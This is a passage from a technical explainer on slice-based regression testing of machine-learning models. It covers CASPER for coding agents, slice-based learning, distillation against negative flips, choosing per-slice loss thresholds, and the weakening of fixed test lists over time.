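2. Compute ten measurements from each log, such as the share of steps spent on testing and whether the agent edited the same files as the human fix.
3. Search for slices of roughly 5 to 19 bugs with similar measurements and the same outcome, so that the agent fixed nearly all of the bugs in a slice or nearly none.
4. Run the new version on one to four bugs from each slice.
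5. Have a classifier, trained on earlier changes with known results, predict which slices got worse. It uses the change in failures among the rerun bugs and the fraction of the slice that they represent.
6. Put the slices predicted to be worse at the top of the list, ordered by how much the agent's behaviour changed.

| Change | Bugs fixed before | Bugs fixed after | Slices that got worse | Worse slices the classifier missed |
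|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 replaced by Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 | 20% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet replaced by Claude 4.5 Opus | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 | 34% |
| First prompt revision | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 | 12% |
| Second prompt revision | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 | 25% |

Even the second prompt revision, which raised the share of fixed bugs by nearly 25 points, made a fifth of the slices worse. One to four reruns per slice take 52 to 240 runs instead of 500, which is 52% to 90% fewer, not counting any follow-up on the slices at the top of the list.

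The developers scored each ordering by how early it reached the slices that had got worse. In an evaluation where half of the slices were worse, a perfect order would score about 0.75. Random orders scored 0.40 to 0.45. CASPER scored 0.47 to 0.61, and its higher scores mostly came from more reruns. A random order is a weak baseline because it ignores the reruns. Sorting the slices by the number of rerun bugs that newly failed would have been a fairer comparison, and it requires no classifier.

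The count of damaged slices is also hard to interpret. CASPER counts a slice as worse if even one more bug in it fails. It also builds the slices from the old version's results, so a slice in which the old version fixed everything can only stay the same or get worse. If chance affected those results, some slices would seem to get worse even if the agent hadn't changed. The developers set the model's randomness to zero, but Ma and colleagues point out that answers can vary even then. Running the unchanged agent again would show how many slices get worse by chance, but the evaluation doesn't include this.

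### Repairing a weak slice

The most direct repair is to collect more training examples from the slice. If the slice makes up 0.5% of messages, a team would need to sample about 200,000 at random to get 1,000 new examples, so it would normally use a slicing function to find them. The new examples should include every answer that occurs in the slice. If a team adds only harmless comments that mention Muslims, the model may learn to pass any comment with that word. The team also has to keep some of the new examples out of training, or it can't tell whether the repair worked. Fixes often overcorrect, which is why AdaTest alternates between training and testing.

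Chen and colleagues proposed changing the model as well as the data. In slice-based learning, the developer writes slicing functions, and the model gets two extra components for each slice. One learns to recognise members of the slice, and the other learns to answer them, training only on those members. The model then combines the components, giving more weight to a slice when the input probably belongs to it and the answering component is confident. The slicing functions are needed only in training, so they can be slow or use private data. Some in the paper are crude. As printed, the rule for sentences with "or" would also match "for" and "work".

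| Task | Overall score, ordinary model | Overall score, slice-based model | Average gain over the slices | Largest gain on a slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 57.8 | 58.3 | 2.5 | 19.0 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (RTE) | 67.0 | 69.5 | 4.6 | 10.9 |
| Is there a cyclist in a video frame? | 39.4 | 40.9 | 2.3 | 15.6 |

The scores are averages of five training runs, and only the overall gain on RTE is clearly larger than the variation between runs. The abstract gives 4.6 as an overall improvement, but in the results 4.6 is the average gain across RTE's slices, and the overall gain is 2.5. The largest gains probably overstate the benefit too, since the 19.0 is the best of about eleven CoLA slices, all from a test set of around 1,000 sentences.

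The slice-based model had small losses elsewhere, doing worse on CoLA sentences that end with an adverb and slightly worse on RTE pairs that contain a negation. Training a separate model for each slice reduced the overall CoLA score to 57.2 and added a full copy of the model per slice, whereas slice-based learning increased the model's size by 10% to 12% in total.

Xie and colleagues trained the new model to make fewer errors on items the old model got right. Their method, distillation, adds a penalty for these errors during training. It cut them by 31% when the new model was the same size as the old one and by 36% when it was larger. Letting five new models vote cut them by 56% and 21%, respectively.

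The results for particular abilities were less even. On the synonym test, distillation reduced newly broken cases from 77% to 20%, but voting only reduced them to 62%. On a test of "he" and "she", distillation increased newly broken cases from 12% to 41%, though results varied widely between training runs. A team that tracked only the total number of broken items could miss both problems. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) also warns that protecting a model's performance on existing categories may leave it worse at newly added ones.

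### How much loss should a slice be allowed?

Ma and colleagues call for a threshold per slice but give no rule for choosing it. Small slices would often fail by chance under the obvious rule that no slice may lose more than 2 points. Suppose routine retraining changes the result on 6% of items, fixing half of them and breaking half, which is close to what Xie and colleagues found for BERT. A slice of 100 items would then fail about 15% of the time even if the model had not really become worse on it. With 50 such slices, an average of about seven would fail on each update. A slice of 1,000 items would fail less than 1% of the time.

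A team could instead block a release only when a loss is statistically significant, but this would give small slices almost no protection. In a slice of 20 items, the new version would have to break at least five items and fix none, a drop of 25 points, for the loss to be significant at the 5% level.

It makes more sense to choose the tolerable loss first, according to the harm an error does, and then work out how many items are needed to check it. Let c be the share of items whose result changes in routine retraining and d the tolerable loss. To rule out a larger loss with 95% confidence, and still pass a harmless update 80% of the time, a team needs about

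items needed = 6.2 × c / d²

With c at 6%, this comes to about 150 items for a tolerable loss of 5 points, 930 for 2 points and 3,700 for 1 point. If a slice makes up 0.5% of messages, finding 930 items would take 186,000 random messages, so strict limits on rare slices are realistic only with a good slicing function or written tests.

Few teams could do this for every slice. For messages about self-harm, a team might release a new version only if the data rule out a loss beyond the limit. For film trivia, it might release unless the data show a clear loss. When there are too few items to tell, the team would hold the new version back under the first rule and release it under the second.

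To compare a large loss for a few users with a small loss for many, a team can calculate the expected harm in each slice by multiplying its number of messages by the rise in its error rate and the harm each error does. Out of a million messages, a slice with a 0.5% share whose error rate rises by 2 percentage points produces 100 more errors, and a slice with a 20% share whose error rate rises by 0.1 points produces 200 more. If an error in the rare slice does three times as much harm, the expected harm is greater there. The shares have to come from actual use, because a test set may contain a very different mix. Adding up harms this way lets small gains for many people outweigh a severe loss for a few, so a team may also want an absolute limit for some slices.

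### When the list becomes a target

If a team uses the same slices and items for every release, passing becomes weaker evidence over time. One reason is the winner's curse. Suppose a team trains ten candidate versions that are equally good on a slice of 100 items, with the same routine variation as before. The top-scoring candidate will look about 2.7 points better on that slice than it is.

Training a model on its listed weaknesses can make it worse overall. Ribeiro and Lundberg's model for detecting duplicate questions learned CheckList's templates but became worse at the task itself.

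A list of slices also reflects the failures of the models examined when it was written. In Cacioli's data, there was little correlation (0.11) between the questions that changed for Llama and those that changed for Qwen. When a team moves to another model family, the new model may therefore pass the tests on the old list but have weak slices that go untested. The team can keep the list to check for failures that must not return, replace the test items regularly, and search each new version for slices that aren't on the list. Labeling a few hundred examples from a random sample of current traffic would also help, since neither the list nor the training has shaped those labels.
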